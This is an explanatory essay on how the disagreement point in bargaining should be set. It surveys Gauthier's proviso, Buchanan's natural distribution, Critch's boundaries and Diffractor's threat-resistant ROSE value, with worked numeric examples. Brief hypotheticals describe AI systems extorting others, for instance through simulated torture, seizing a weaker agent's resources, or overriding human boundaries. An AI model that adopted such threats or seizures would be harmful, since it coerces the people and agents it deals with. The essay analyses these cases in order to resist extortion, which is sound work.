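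Treutlein suggests a fallback between the two candidates. Each player gets the best it can secure when the others may form any groups and make any efficient deals among themselves, but may not do harm merely to gain leverage. In the example this gives (5, 5, 5), because the third player can't count on the first two acting separately. Under his assumptions, there is always a deal that gives everyone at least this fallback and that no group would want to leave. However, the Nash solution isn't always such a deal. With (5, 5, 5) as the baseline, it gives (7, 7, 11), and the first two players would prefer to leave and get 8 each.

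### Threats over the long-term future

In Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill hope that groups with different values could bargain over the long-term future and each get much of what it wants, but they worry about extortion. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives up resources. Whether or not he gives them up, Bob may then regard the world as worse than it would have been without Alice. The world without Alice is one reading of the non-interaction baseline.

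Threats that people carry out could do a lot of damage even if they are rare. Suppose they use 1 percent of all resources and produce the worst possible outcomes. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls by only 2 percentage points. But if they count 100 times as much, the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

The coco value leaves out this loss because it assumes the parties always agree. In the running example, a failed deal lowers the total from 20 to 10 if the fallback is Leave alone, and from 20 to −17 if it is the worse version of Harm. If 5 percent of deals fail, the average loss is 0.5 in the first case and 1.85 in the second.

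Extortion can also do harm when every threat succeeds. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. A rule that divides resources according to the strongest threats would have the same effect, because it rewards whoever is prepared to do the most damage. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that threats could make some futures worse than extinction.

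A legal system could forbid such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that all sides would accept a system that reliably did so, or that it would last. Existing law often makes it a crime to threaten violence but doesn't forbid every threat that could destroy something of value, and they suspect it would be very hard to decide objectively which threats to forbid.

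## The baseline as what each agent is entitled to

A natural objection to the threat baseline is that B has no right to harm A, so its power to do so shouldn't affect the price. On an entitlement view, this is a reason to exclude both Harm and Grab from the disagreement point, even if B would certainly do one of them if talks failed. The baseline is then a standard that B may fail to meet, so predicting what B would do isn't enough to determine it.

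Philosophers who derive morality or government from a hypothetical agreement have argued over the baseline for decades, because their agreement also needs a disagreement point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that point may be more or less hostile, depending on how each theorist pictures life without moral rules.

### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) gives the most developed defence of something like the non-interaction baseline. He tries to show that self-interested agents would accept moral constraints as part of a bargain, and aims to derive morality from "the non-moral premises of rational choice" (quoted in Moore, *Gauthier contractarian morality*).

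Gauthier rejects two starting points for the bargain: the outcome of non-cooperative behaviour, which the economist James Buchanan had proposed, and the threat point. Either would let an agent enter the bargain with gains from coercion, and the result would then be unfair even if the procedure were fair.

The replacement is John Locke's condition that anyone taking land from the commons leave "enough, and as good" for others. The philosopher Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier extends the ban to all dealings between agents who hope to cooperate. The resulting rule, the proviso, forbids worsening another's situation except to avoid worsening one's own. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, compares your situation with what you could have expected in my absence. I worsen your situation if you end up with less than that, but not if I merely fail to improve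 it.

Assume A made the goods B might grab, so they wouldn't exist without A. A would have 6 without B, and B would have 4 without A. Grab leaves A with 3 less than that and B with 1 more, so the proviso forbids it. Harm leaves A with 6 less, and B could avoid it at no loss. B may refuse to help, since A would get no help without B either. What Gauthier calls the initial bargaining position is therefore (6, 4).

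Gauthier gets from the baseline to a deal without using the Nash solution. Each agent first claims the most it could have while the other keeps its baseline payoff, so A claims 16 and B claims 14. The agents then give up equal fractions of the gains they claimed. Both claimed a gain of 10, so each gives up half, and the result is (11, 9), the same as before.

This is a worked-out version of what the defender described in 2010. It has a definite test, comparison with the other party's absence, and applies it only to the starting position. The proviso would be a very weak test of the final deal, because A ends up with more than 6 at any price below 11. Even the deal that follows from the threat of Harm, (8.5, 11.5), would pass.

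Applying the proviso also requires information that the payoff table lacks. In the workshop story, B would make its smoke even if A didn't exist, so it gains nothing from A's presence. Gauthier discusses a similar case, in which someone upstream dumps waste in a river and harms someone downstream. If the two have no other dealings, the polluter isn't taking advantage of anyone and doesn't violate the proviso. But once they hope to cooperate, the polluter has to compensate the other or dispose of the waste another way. So if B wants to sell its waste heat to A, it must either compensate A by 3 for the smoke or give up 1 by fitting the filter. B loses less by fitting the filter, so the baseline is (6, 4) again.

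### Goods that would exist anyway

The result in the running example depends on the assumption that A made the goods, and it can change if nobody made them. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, shows this with an imaginary world of Buchanan's in which a single scarce good falls from the sky onto two people in fixed amounts. Gauthier thinks that each should start with whatever falls on them. But if one of them were absent, that person's portion would land on the ground, and the other could pick it up. So someone who takes the other's portion is no better off than they would be if the other were absent, and they haven't violated the proviso.

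| Origin of A's 3 units | B's payoff in A's absence | Does the proviso forbid Grab? | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made them | 4 | Yes | (11, 9) |
| They fell on A by chance | 5 | No | (9, 11) |

Most goods are a mixture of the two. If a farmer uses a fertile field that a neighbour would otherwise have farmed, the neighbour may take enough of the crop to make up for having to use poorer land, and owes the farmer nothing for it. In Torek's variation, the neighbour is allergic to corn. She seizes the farmer's corn, burns it and spreads the ash to enrich her own soil. She hasn't violated the proviso, because without the farmer she would have had the richer soil to begin with.

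Even when the goods come from A's work, the proviso at first requires only that B leave A no worse off. Suppose A has made a tool that is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. B may take it without asking, pay A 3, and keep the whole gain of 4. If B needed A's agreement to take the tool, an equal split of the gain would set the price at 5.

Gauthier tries to fill this gap with the story of Eve, who wants part of an island for her family's exclusive use. If others keep off, she can farm intensively on a plot small enough that everyone else is better off too. Torek replies that her security is just other people keeping off, and whether they have a duty to do so is the question in dispute. If someone takes her produce and compensates her in full, she is as well off as she would be if that person didn't exist.

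Torek's objection is right about windfalls. The absence test needs a theory of property to handle them, as it does for the unclaimed ore deposit, and the proviso doesn't provide one.

### Starting from predation

Buchanan drew the opposite conclusion from the same imaginary world in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Each person can put effort into taking the other's portion and defending their own, until neither can gain by changing how much effort they put into each. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. Both people can gain by agreeing to stop, because the effort is wasted. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* describes the natural distribution as the position from which people negotiate a constitution. Buchanan himself insists, in his text on Econlib, that "we start from here, from where we are".

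In the running example, the natural distribution is the same as no-deal play, so the deal is (9, 11). In Buchanan's imaginary world, suppose that 10 units fall on each person, that B steals 4 of A's, and that each spends effort worth 2 on attack and defence. A ends up with 4 and B with 12. If both stop attacking and defending, they save 4 in total, and splitting that equally gives (6, 14). A now hands over 4 units each time the good falls, even though B no longer steals anything.

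Gauthier doubts that A has any reason to keep paying. As Torek reports the argument, the threat of a return to predation is unreal because it would benefit nobody, and paying a retired predator encourages new ones. But the threat is real in this example, because if A stops paying, B gets 12 by going back to theft and only 10 by staying peaceful. The argument works better in the running example, where B gets 9 at the lower price and only 5 by grabbing. Even there, A would rather pay the higher price and keep 9 than end up with 3. Neither side has much reason to refuse the other's price, so the argument doesn't favour one price over the other.

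Gauthier makes the same point with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal forcing the slaves to work, and the slaves suffer. Both would be better off if the masters put away their whips and the slaves served them willingly, so they agree to this. Once free, the former slaves ask why they should go on serving, since only the whips made service worthwhile. Buchanan was more willing to accept such a bargain. According to Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019), he thought it conceivable that people would give up their personhood in return for less predation and defence.

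The story is persuasive if the masters have lost the power to coerce. If they can quickly regain it, the former slaves may do best to keep serving. Gauthier claims only that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and allows that ideology, history or unequal technology can sustain such cooperation. An AI system with much better weapons than its neighbours would have that technological advantage.

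Others who base morality on agreement have sided with Buchanan on the general issue. In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) argues that the baseline is what would happen if the negotiators failed to agree, not what would have happened if they had never met.

### Whether rationality leads to the proviso

Gauthier held that rational agents would accept the proviso because doing so makes them acceptable partners. In his theory, agents can tell with some reliability which kinds of bargains others will keep, and a rational agent keeps only bargains that are close to fair. If B can see that A won't honour a price above 6, B does best to ask for 6.

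But B could be equally firm about a price of 8. This is the game of Chicken from earlier, and the agents' rationality doesn't determine which of them should give way. Only someone who already accepts the proviso can say that A's firmness is fair and B's is extortion.

The proviso also stops binding B when A has little to offer. Suppose B can't help A, so its only moves are Leave alone, Grab and Harm. B gets 4 if it follows the proviso and 5 if it grabs. A could give B 2 to stay away, which would yield (4, 6), but that bargain uses Grab as its baseline. Gauthier accepts that the proviso binds agents only where they expect to gain from cooperation, and that it no longer binds an agent that would do better without cooperating. On this theory, a powerful AI that wants nothing from a weaker agent except its resources therefore has no reason to leave it alone.

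Lehning objects that the agents never agreed on the starting rights. They come to the bargain with different talents and possessions, and everything that follows depends on these. He suggests two agreements, one on the starting rights and another on how to divide the gains. This would fit better with the idea of morals by agreement, but the first agreement would need its own disagreement point, and the same dispute would arise over that.

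Gauthier's second argument relies on impartiality. He argues that an ideal actor who doesn't know which person in society she is would choose the proviso, because she wouldn't want others to profit at her expense. But John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they are, and Lehning points out that Rawls thought it made no sense to ask what each would have had outside society. So not knowing who you are doesn't lead to the absence baseline by itself. Gauthier also needs the premise that people's talents, and what they could do with them alone, are theirs to bargain with. He calls this starting point "in no way arbitrary", but someone can reject it without making a mistake in reasoning about their own interests.

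So the proviso assumes some morality before the bargaining starts. An arbitrator could still use it, since an arbitrator's standard must be defensible but need not be derived from self-interest. It is much less useful for predicting what two agents will do or for persuading B.

### The expected and the required

Nozick met a similar difficulty in a 1969 essay on coercion. He distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and the two can differ. In one of his cases, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the usual day, but a threat when compared with how the owner ought to behave.

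Nozick thought it was a threat, but he didn't conclude that morality always sets the baseline. In another case, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money refuses to sell unless the addict beats someone up. This also seems to be a threat, even though the dealer has no duty to supply drugs. Nozick tentatively suggested that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, the baseline is whichever the recipient prefers, which is the morally required course for the slave and the usual one for the addict.

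Suppose B has been grabbing from A every month and now asks for 2 to stop. The usual course gives A 3 and the required course gives A 6. A prefers the required course, so B is making a threat. This rule can classify a single proposal, but it is awkward as a baseline for a bargain, because both agents are then recipients. B prefers the usual course, which gives it 5. If each agent gets the figure it prefers, the baseline is (6, 5), which again no move by B would produce.

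The philosopher David Zimmerman objected in 1981 to putting morality into the baseline. People ask whether a proposal is coercive partly to decide whether it is wrong, but a moral baseline requires them to settle much of that question first. He imagined a factory owner who kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and then offers him a badly paid job there. A second factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. For Zimmerman, only the first offer is coercive, because only the first owner is keeping the worker from a better starting position.

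This comes close to the absence test without relying on a theory of rights. Without the kidnapper, the worker would be at home, but without the second owner he would still be on the island. It also gives a clear answer about the indifferent bystander at the pond, who didn't put the child in the water. But it can't settle every dispute about property. If A fences off the unclaimed ore and offers B a job mining it, A is keeping B from a better position. Whether this counts against A depends on whether A may build the fence.

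### Boundaries between agents

If neither rationality nor morality supplies an uncontroversial baseline, physical facts might. In a passage quoted in *Buchanan and Anarchism*, Buchanan considered the possibility that a social contract could start from the natural boundaries of people's rights, if such boundaries existed. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes that living systems do have such boundaries and that utility theory has overlooked them.

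Critch starts from the fact that a utility function has no natural zero. A disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if the talks fail, would supply one if it stayed fixed during the talks, but often it doesn't. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, the other party may call the police instead of just going home, so what happens in the talks changes what each side gets outside them. Critch concludes that a fixed disagreement point needs protection, as a home protects people who leave an argument and go back to their own affairs.

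By a boundary, Critch means a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and that isn't just a matter of the system's own opinion. Examples include a cell membrane, skin, a fence, a firewall and a national border. To find the disagreement point, one asks three questions in turn:

- Is there a physical boundary around each agent, and is it strong?
- If not, does a social convention protect it?
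- If not, would the agents have agreed to respect it before they knew which of them they would be?

In the running example, the safe would be a strong boundary, and a realist about the disagreement point would also choose (6, 4) if it were in place. The same is largely true of a convention that reliably deters B. The proposal differs from realism only in the case raised by the third question, where nothing actually stops B.

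The answer to that question depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of turning out to be A or B, and 10 percent of talks fail. It can expect 10 when talks succeed, whichever baseline applies. When they fail, it can expect 5 at Leave alone and 4 at Grab, so it would agree in advance to respect A's boundary. But if grabbing raised B's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the average at Grab would be 5.5, and the agent would prefer to let B grab. An agent answering the third question would therefore choose the fallback with the higher average payoff, and would protect a boundary only when respecting it is efficient.

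Boundaries add information that the payoff table lacks, because one can look for them in a causal description of the agents. A later post in the series defines them using Markov blankets, sets of variables through which all influence between a system and its surroundings must pass. A blanket can show where B's actions reach A, but smoke, theft and unrequested help all cross it, so one also needs a rule for which crossings count as violations. The method is also of little use when the boundary itself is in dispute, as in wars, which Critch observes are largely about where the new borders will be.

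### Bargains below bargains

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov responded to the point that each side can affect the other's payoff outside the talks. This suggested to him that agents also bargain within the fallbacks, which creates a hierarchy of bargains. The agents first negotiate while respecting each other's boundaries. If that fails, the conflict escalates, and they negotiate again with tighter and less comfortable boundaries. Each further failure leads to another such step.

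The steps in the running example could be Leave alone, Grab and Harm. Suppose the agents split the surplus equally at every stage. Once B has started to harm A, they would settle on (8.5, 11.5). If both foresee this, B won't accept less than 11.5 at the earlier stages, so they agree on (8.5, 11.5) at the outset and nobody escalates. Harm therefore determines the agreement, and non-interaction has no effect on it, even though the talks begin there.

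The higher steps matter only if conflicts sometimes stop at them. Suppose that when talks fail at Leave alone or Grab, the agents have an even chance of going no further. The deal at the outset is then about (9.9, 10.1), between the results for Leave alone and Grab. Even an unreliable norm against escalation would therefore help A, and a completely reliable one would bring the deal back to (11, 9).

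Nesov placed the worst violation at the bottom of the hierarchy, where one agent forces the other's surroundings into a state that the other can no longer evaluate. He stressed that this is bad in a different way from a low payoff. An AI could override every human boundary and still produce an excellent outcome by human standards. On a smaller scale, if B enters A's workshop uninvited and does the helpful work, A's payoff rises to 17, but B has crossed a boundary that Leave alone respects. A boundary baseline therefore protects against crossings that payoffs don't measure.

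### Agents with alien values

Agents with very different goals might still come to respect each other's boundaries. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory and active inference, a theory of how organisms maintain themselves, to argue that preserving boundaries makes sense over time. This is plausible for agents that meet repeatedly and can hurt each other. But an agent can detect a boundary without having a reason to respect it. For example, a paperclip maximiser could identify human skin precisely and still care only about the iron in the blood.

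The proviso and the boundary proposal can also disagree about what counts as interference. Suppose an AI tortures simulated people on its own hardware to extort a friendly AI, as in the 2010 exchange. It has crossed no physical boundary between the two. The proviso forbids the torture because it makes the friendly AI's situation worse than it would be if the torturer were absent, and does so for the torturer's gain. But if the torturer would run the same simulations anyway for research, the proviso permits them too. The friendly AI would be unlikely to accept either baseline as a fair account of what it has to lose.

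Each agent's own preferences determine whether it is worse off than it would be in the other's absence, so the comparison doesn't require shared values. It does require knowing what each agent would be like without the other, which can be hard to establish for artificial agents. Suppose B learned its trade from A's records and would earn only 1 if A had never existed. With (6, 1) as the baseline, the deal is (12.5, 7.5) and A pays 4.5 for help instead of 6. B could reply that it has its skills now, wherever they came from, and that the baseline should be what each agent would earn if A left today. An agent that accepts the proviso still has to choose between these two baselines.

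## Bargaining rules that barely depend on the baseline

If two agents can't agree on a baseline, they could look for a division rule that barely depends on it. In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) as a replacement for the coco value, under which agents profit from inventing new ways to hurt each other.

In the running example, the ROSE value is (15, 5). B helps A, and A pays 2 for the help. If they instead split the surplus over a baseline, A pays 6 when the baseline is Leave alone, 8 when it is Grab and 8.5 when it is Harm. The ROSE payment stays at 2 however much damage Harm would do.

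### An axiom about costless threats

Suppose each agent gets buttons that destroy part of the other's payoff. An agent can press a button alongside any other move without reducing its own payoff. The threat-resistance axiom requires that adding these buttons leave everyone's share unchanged, however destructive they are. Otherwise, an agent could gain by acquiring a button and promising not to press it. Under a threat-resistant rule, both agents in the earlier example would do better to save their money than to spend 8 on a weapon.

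Using no-deal play as the disagreement point doesn't satisfy this axiom. It removes B's reason to threaten Harm, because Harm would lower B's own payoff, but B loses nothing by pressing a button. Suppose B can smash A's workshop while grabbing, which would leave A with −20 and give B an extra 0.01 in enjoyment. B now does best by grabbing and smashing, so the disagreement point moves from (3, 5) to (−20, 5.01). If they split the surplus equally, A's payoff falls from 9 to about −2.5.

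The example also shows a failure of continuity, the requirement that tiny changes in preferences change the deal only slightly. Diffractor rejected an equal split over B's favourite move for this reason. Under the ROSE value, B's enjoyment of the smashing raises its share by only 0.01.

### The proof when one agent can only pay

Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only acceptable division when A can do nothing except pay and B has any number of moves. The proof uses threat resistance and four other axioms:

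- Maximin dominance: each agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.
- Pareto optimality: the agents don't settle for less than the best total.
- Redundancy: adding or removing a move that only duplicates others changes nothing.
- Monotonicity for B: B's share can't fall when it gains a move or rise when it loses one.

In the running example, the proof has four steps.

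1. Start with a smaller game in which B has only Help, at (17, 3), and a new move called Settle, at (15, 5). A gets at least 15 without paying anything, and B can get 5 by settling. Only 20 is available, so maximin dominance leaves only (15, 5).
2. Give B buttons that lower either agent's payoff by any amount up to some large limit. By threat resistance, the result is still (15, 5).
3. Add Leave alone, Grab and Harm. Each has the same payoffs as settling and then pressing buttons. For example, Leave alone is the same as settling and then destroying 9 of A's payoff and 1 of B's. By redundancy, the result doesn't change.
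4. Remove Settle and the buttons, which leaves the original four moves. B has lost moves, so its share can't rise above 5. It can still get 5 by grabbing, so its share can't fall below 5 either. By Pareto optimality, A gets the other 15.

If Harm left A with −20 instead of 0, B would need to destroy 35 of A's payoff instead of 15 to imitate Harm in the third step, but the result would be the same. In general, B gets the highest payoff it could get for itself, and A gets the rest of the highest possible total.

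The third step treats Leave alone the same as Harm, because both have the same payoffs as settling and then destroying something. B therefore can't raise the price above 2 by threatening either to hurt A or to withhold its help. A defender of non-interaction should dislike this equal treatment. In the 2010 exchange, the sceptic restated an offer to make 100 paperclips as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could. The proof relies on the same kind of restatement, which here determines the price.

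The defender can avoid this result by rejecting redundancy. Helping A and then destroying the results is not the same as leaving A alone, even if A ends up with 6 and B with 4 either way. But the defender would then need a reason from outside the payoff table to distinguish moves with identical payoffs.

### The baker's complaint

A commenter on the proposal objected that an honest baker couldn't make a living under this rule. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so Alice has to pay only a cent to make selling it the better choice.

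The commenter suggested that Bob could phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he is better off baking only if she commits to paying at least that much, so the price is $1.01. If she has only a 50% chance of wanting bread, she could commit to paying $1.01 whether or not she wants the loaf, or $2.02 only if she does. This gets more complicated if Alice might want the bread a lot or only slightly, because she would prefer to pay less than the average in either case.

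This covers Bob's costs but leaves him only a cent of profit. If the loaf is worth $5 to Alice and they bargain before he bakes, the Nash solution gives a price of $3. Under the ROSE value, he gets more than $1.01 only if he has something better to do, such as baking for another customer who would pay $3. If he can't reach Alice in advance, he does better not to bake.

The same problem arises in the running example. Suppose B hasn't yet learned how to help A, so the best total is 10. The ROSE value is then (5, 5), and A pays B 1 to leave it alone. Once B learns to help, the total rises to 20 and the ROSE value becomes (15, 5). The ROSE value removes the reward for developing weapons, but here it also removes B's reward for learning to help, because A gets the whole gain of 10. With an equal split over Grab, the deal would change from (4, 6) to (9, 11), and B would gain 5.

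Diffractor noticed that under the ROSE value no agent gets more than the highest payoff it could have had in the game without payments. This seemed strange for agents that can greatly benefit others but gain little themselves, and Diffractor was not sure how to interpret it.

### Random initiative

When both agents have moves, the ROSE value depends on how much each could extract from the other by moving first. Suppose A commits to a strategy and B then replies. The most A can extract is

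(the best total B's reply could bring about) − (the most B could get for itself by replying)

because A has to pay B enough to make up for the reply that B would otherwise choose. Let E(A) be the largest amount A can extract with any of its strategies, including randomized ones, and let E(B) be the same for B. A's share is then

½ × (the best total) + ½ × (E(A) − E(B))

and B gets the rest. The coco value has the same form, but with the value of a contest over the difference in payoffs in place of E(A) − E(B). A costless weapon can't increase E(A), because firing it lowers the best total and B's best payoff by the same amount.

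One can also describe the rule as a coin toss. The winner commits to a move and works out how much it could extract. The loser then proposes the joint plan with the highest total, gives the winner the amount the winner would have extracted, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average over the two results of the toss.

In the coco example, the hot-dog sellers earn the highest total, $240, when the first is at the airport and the second is at the beach.

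- If the first seller has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The second would then earn $100 by going to the beach as well. If the second went to the airport instead, the two would earn $180 together, so the first could pay the second enough to match its $100 and keep $80. The second proposes the best joint plan instead, gives the first its $80 and keeps $160.
- If the second seller has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The first would earn $50 there and $40 at the airport, so the second pays it $10 to go to the airport and keeps $190.

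The average is $65 for the first seller and $175 for the second, compared with $95 and $145 under the coco value. The second seller now pays the first seller $25 instead of $55 to stay at the airport.

Taking the average also settles how to choose the fallback from many possible correlated equilibria, which *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* left open. At the unclaimed ore deposit, whichever agent has the initiative mines and gets 10, while the other works elsewhere for 4. Averaging the two cases gives a ROSE value of (7, 7), so nobody has to choose between an equilibrium that favours A and one that favours B.

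The rule assumes that the agent with the initiative can commit to a move, but not to a policy such as harming the other agent unless it receives 8. Diffractor considered agents that choose policies for responding to moves, then policies for responding to policies, and so on. At the higher levels, each agent threatens to do as much damage as it can unless the other gives in. The ROSE value stops at the lowest level, the only one at which neither agent tries to extort the other. So when both agents can act, the protection against threats comes partly from an assumption about which commitments are possible, and an updateless agent that can commit to a policy might not accept it.

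The argument for the rule is also weaker in this case. Diffractor adapted the earlier proof to two active agents but wasn't satisfied with the axioms it needed, and didn't know whether the rule would follow from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

With more than two agents, Diffractor first tried to combine the two-agent rule with the Shapley value, but this didn't work. In one counterexample, people share a house with a bomb, which is treated as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Someone could pay it $1 not to explode, but whichever group it joins becomes responsible for the payment. The bomb therefore lowers the value of almost every group by 1, so its Shapley value is close to −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by exploding. In the final version, the players are put in a random order of initiative, and each claims what it adds in that order.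 This guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone, so the bomb gets its $1.

### Bargaining without payments

If the agents can't pay each other, the rule uses the exchange rate between their payoffs along the Pareto frontier. An agent's maximum demand is its highest payoff among the outcomes that leave the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. A ROSE point is a point on the frontier where both agents fall equally short of their maximum demands, with the shortfalls compared at the local exchange rate.

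Suppose A and B must divide 10 units of a resource, and each values every unit at 1. The table shows the results for three disagreement points.

| Disagreement point | The most A and B could demand | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 and 10 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (−5, 0) | 10 and 10 | (2.5, 7.5) | (5, 5) |
| (4, 0) | 10 and 6 | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |

In the second row, A would lose 5 if the talks failed. This weakens A's position under the Nash solution, but it doesn't affect the ROSE point, because B could never have demanded more than all 10 units. In the third row, A would refuse anything below 4, so B can't demand more than 6. The disagreement point affects the ROSE point only when it limits what one side can demand. If two people have settled on a fair deal and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree, they can keep the same deal unless the old disagreement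 point was limiting one side's demands.

This invariance would prevent the reversal in the "deep democracy" example. Whether the default is the status quo or the worst possible outcome, the impartial worldview could demand Option 2 and the local worldview could demand Option 1. In both cases, the ROSE point is an even lottery between the two options. The invariance also gives agents no reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, except where doing so would limit the other side's demands.

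### Comparison with a coin flip

A simple alternative to bargaining is to flip a coin and let the winner choose its favourite outcome from those the loser wouldn't walk away from. If both agents know this will happen, neither gains by lying about which outcome it likes best. Every ROSE point is at least as good for each agent as this coin flip is on average.

For example, suppose A's favourite outcome is (10, 0), B's is (0, 10), a compromise gives (8, 8), and the agents can choose lotteries among these. If the talks fail, both get 0. A coin flip between the two favourites gives each agent an average of 5. The compromise is a ROSE point because each agent falls 2 short of its maximum and, at a one-for-one exchange rate between their utilities, no available outcome has a higher total.

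At a ROSE point, neither agent can get less than its average payoff from the two agents' favourite outcomes. This is because, at the ROSE point's own exchange rate, no feasible outcome is worth more in total, and both agents fall equally short of the most they could demand. If A got less than its average, B's favourite would be worth more in total than the ROSE point, which is impossible.

Diffractor pointed out that the Nash solution doesn't always do as well as the coin flip. However, Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, states that it does, and *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) reports that most bargaining solutions do. They seem to differ on what the loser of the toss receives. Suppose the agents can choose any lottery between (1, 10) and (10, 9), and both get 0 without a deal. The Nash solution is (10,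 9). If the winner picks its favourite outcome and the loser gets whatever comes with it, the coin flip averages (5.5, 9.5), which is better for the second agent than the Nash solution. If the loser gets only its disagreement payoff of 0, the average is (5, 5), and the Nash solution is better for both.

The only ROSE point in this example is (5.5, 9.5). Compared with the Nash solution, B gains 0.5 and A loses 4.5. The Nash solution gives little weight to B's preference for 10 over 9, because both are far above 0. The ROSE point gives it as much weight as A's preference for 10 over 1, because these are the outcomes in dispute. Both treatments are defensible, so fairness doesn't obviously require doing at least as well as this coin flip.

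### More than one ROSE point

The example with the compromise at (8, 8) has two other ROSE points, at (8.75, 5) and (5, 8.75). Each is a lottery between the compromise and one agent's favourite outcome. If each agent insists on the point that favours it, they have no deal.

This isn't just an accident of Diffractor's construction. In *The Nash rationing problem*, Mariotti and Villar (2005) studied how to divide losses instead of gains. They proved that no solution that always selects a single point satisfies the obvious translation of Nash's axioms. Their solution selects the points that maximise a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, with weights that make everyone's weighted losses equal. If one measures each agent's loss from the most it could demand, this is the condition for a ROSE point.

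Diffractor suggested bargaining over which ROSE point to choose. No ROSE point in the example gives either agent less than 5, so the agents could agree that each will get at least 5 if the next round of talks fails. With (5, 5) as the new disagreement point, each agent's worst ROSE point gives it about 6.9, which rises to about 7.6 after another round. With more rounds, the guaranteed payoffs approach 8, and the compromise is the only outcome left.

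*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) describes a similar procedure. If the talks fail, a coin flip decides which player will choose the outcome, and that player must give the other as much as it can without lowering its own payoff. Neither player will accept less than it expects from the flip, so they can rule out every outcome that gives either of them less and repeat the reasoning with those that remain. Soileau proves that this leaves a single point, because the range of possible payoffs at least halves each time. In the example, the procedure goes through the same steps and also ends at (8, 8).

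Diffractor hadn't proved that the method works for ROSE points in general. A commenter objected that the agents only approach an efficient deal, so a stubborn one could threaten to ruin everything over the small gain that remained. Diffractor replied that they could stop after about ten rounds, with little left to argue over, and that an agent can at least act so that the other doesn't gain by being stubborn. This depends on both agents accepting the guarantee from each round, because an agent's guarantee is worth nothing if the other can bring back the original disagreement point.

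There may also be games without payments that have no ROSE solution. Diffractor had a general theorem about when such solutions exist, but the ROSE value doesn't meet one of its conditions.

### Conditional threats

The buttons in the threat-resistance axiom destroy value whatever the other agent does. A conditional threat, which hurts the other agent only if that agent doesn't give in, can still succeed under the ROSE value.

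Suppose A can also hand its stock over to B in the running example, which ends the game at (2, 6) whatever B does. If A has the initiative, the result is still (15, 5). But if B has the initiative, it can commit to Harm, and A would rather hand over its stock and get 2 than be left with 0. B can therefore extract 6 instead of 5, and A gets 14. The ROSE value is the average of the two results, (14.5, 5.5).

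A loses 0.5 because it now has a way to surrender, so gaining a move can reduce its share. This violates the monotonicity axiom that Kalai and Kalai apply to both players. The violation is necessary because their axioms together lead to the coco value. B's gain depends on what A would hand over, not on how badly Harm would hurt A. If Harm left A with −20, the ROSE value would still be (14.5, 5.5).

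An agent with enough conditional threats could get its favourite outcome whenever it has the initiative. If both agents developed such threats, the result would be roughly a coin flip between their favourite outcomes.

In the comments, Diffractor announced a new rule meant to resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. A later edit described another rule that provably resists them but still needed a lot of work. Neither appears to have become a full post. Diffractor later wrote about other subjects, including updateless decision theory and robust optimisation.

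*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which can limit the damage from conflict even if the agents disagree about what a fair deal is. The ROSE value doesn't protect an agent in this way if its counterpart uses another rule. If A insists on a price of 2 because of the ROSE value and B insists on 8, they are back in a game of Chicken.

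### What remains of the baseline

A rule that doesn't need a given disagreement point can still be vulnerable to threats. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers two roommates who occupy the only available apartment in town. They will have to live together even if they can't agree on any rules, so it is unclear what disagreement would mean. Vartiainen's solution chooses an agreement and a reference outcome together, to maximise the product of the parties' gains from the reference outcome to the agreement. Vartiainen proves that only this solution satisfies natural extensions of Nash's axioms. Some reference outcome is necessary, since earlier work had shown that no rule without one meets the standard axioms.

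But the reference outcome that gives the largest gains is a bad one. Suppose A and B in the running example can't make payments and can only agree on a lottery among B's moves. Harm becomes the reference outcome, and the solution is for B to help about 39 percent of the time and grab otherwise. If Harm instead left A with −20, B would grab every time. So B benefits from a worse threat even though nobody has specified a disagreement point.

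The ROSE value avoids this because its reference is what B could get for itself. In the running example, an equal split over a disagreement point (a, b) gives A a payoff of (20 + a − b)/2. The ROSE value gives A 20 minus B's best payoff. This formula doesn't include the damage B could do to A, but raising B's reference payoff by 1 now lowers A's payoff by 1 instead of 1/2.

The rule still depends on which moves B has. If we remove Grab, B can get at most 4 for itself, by leaving A alone, and the ROSE value becomes (16, 4). The price of help falls from 2 to 1. Someone who thinks B has no right to grab will prefer (16, 4), while a realist will want to keep (15, 5). Leaving A alone matters here only because it is B's most profitable remaining move, not because it involves ignoring A.

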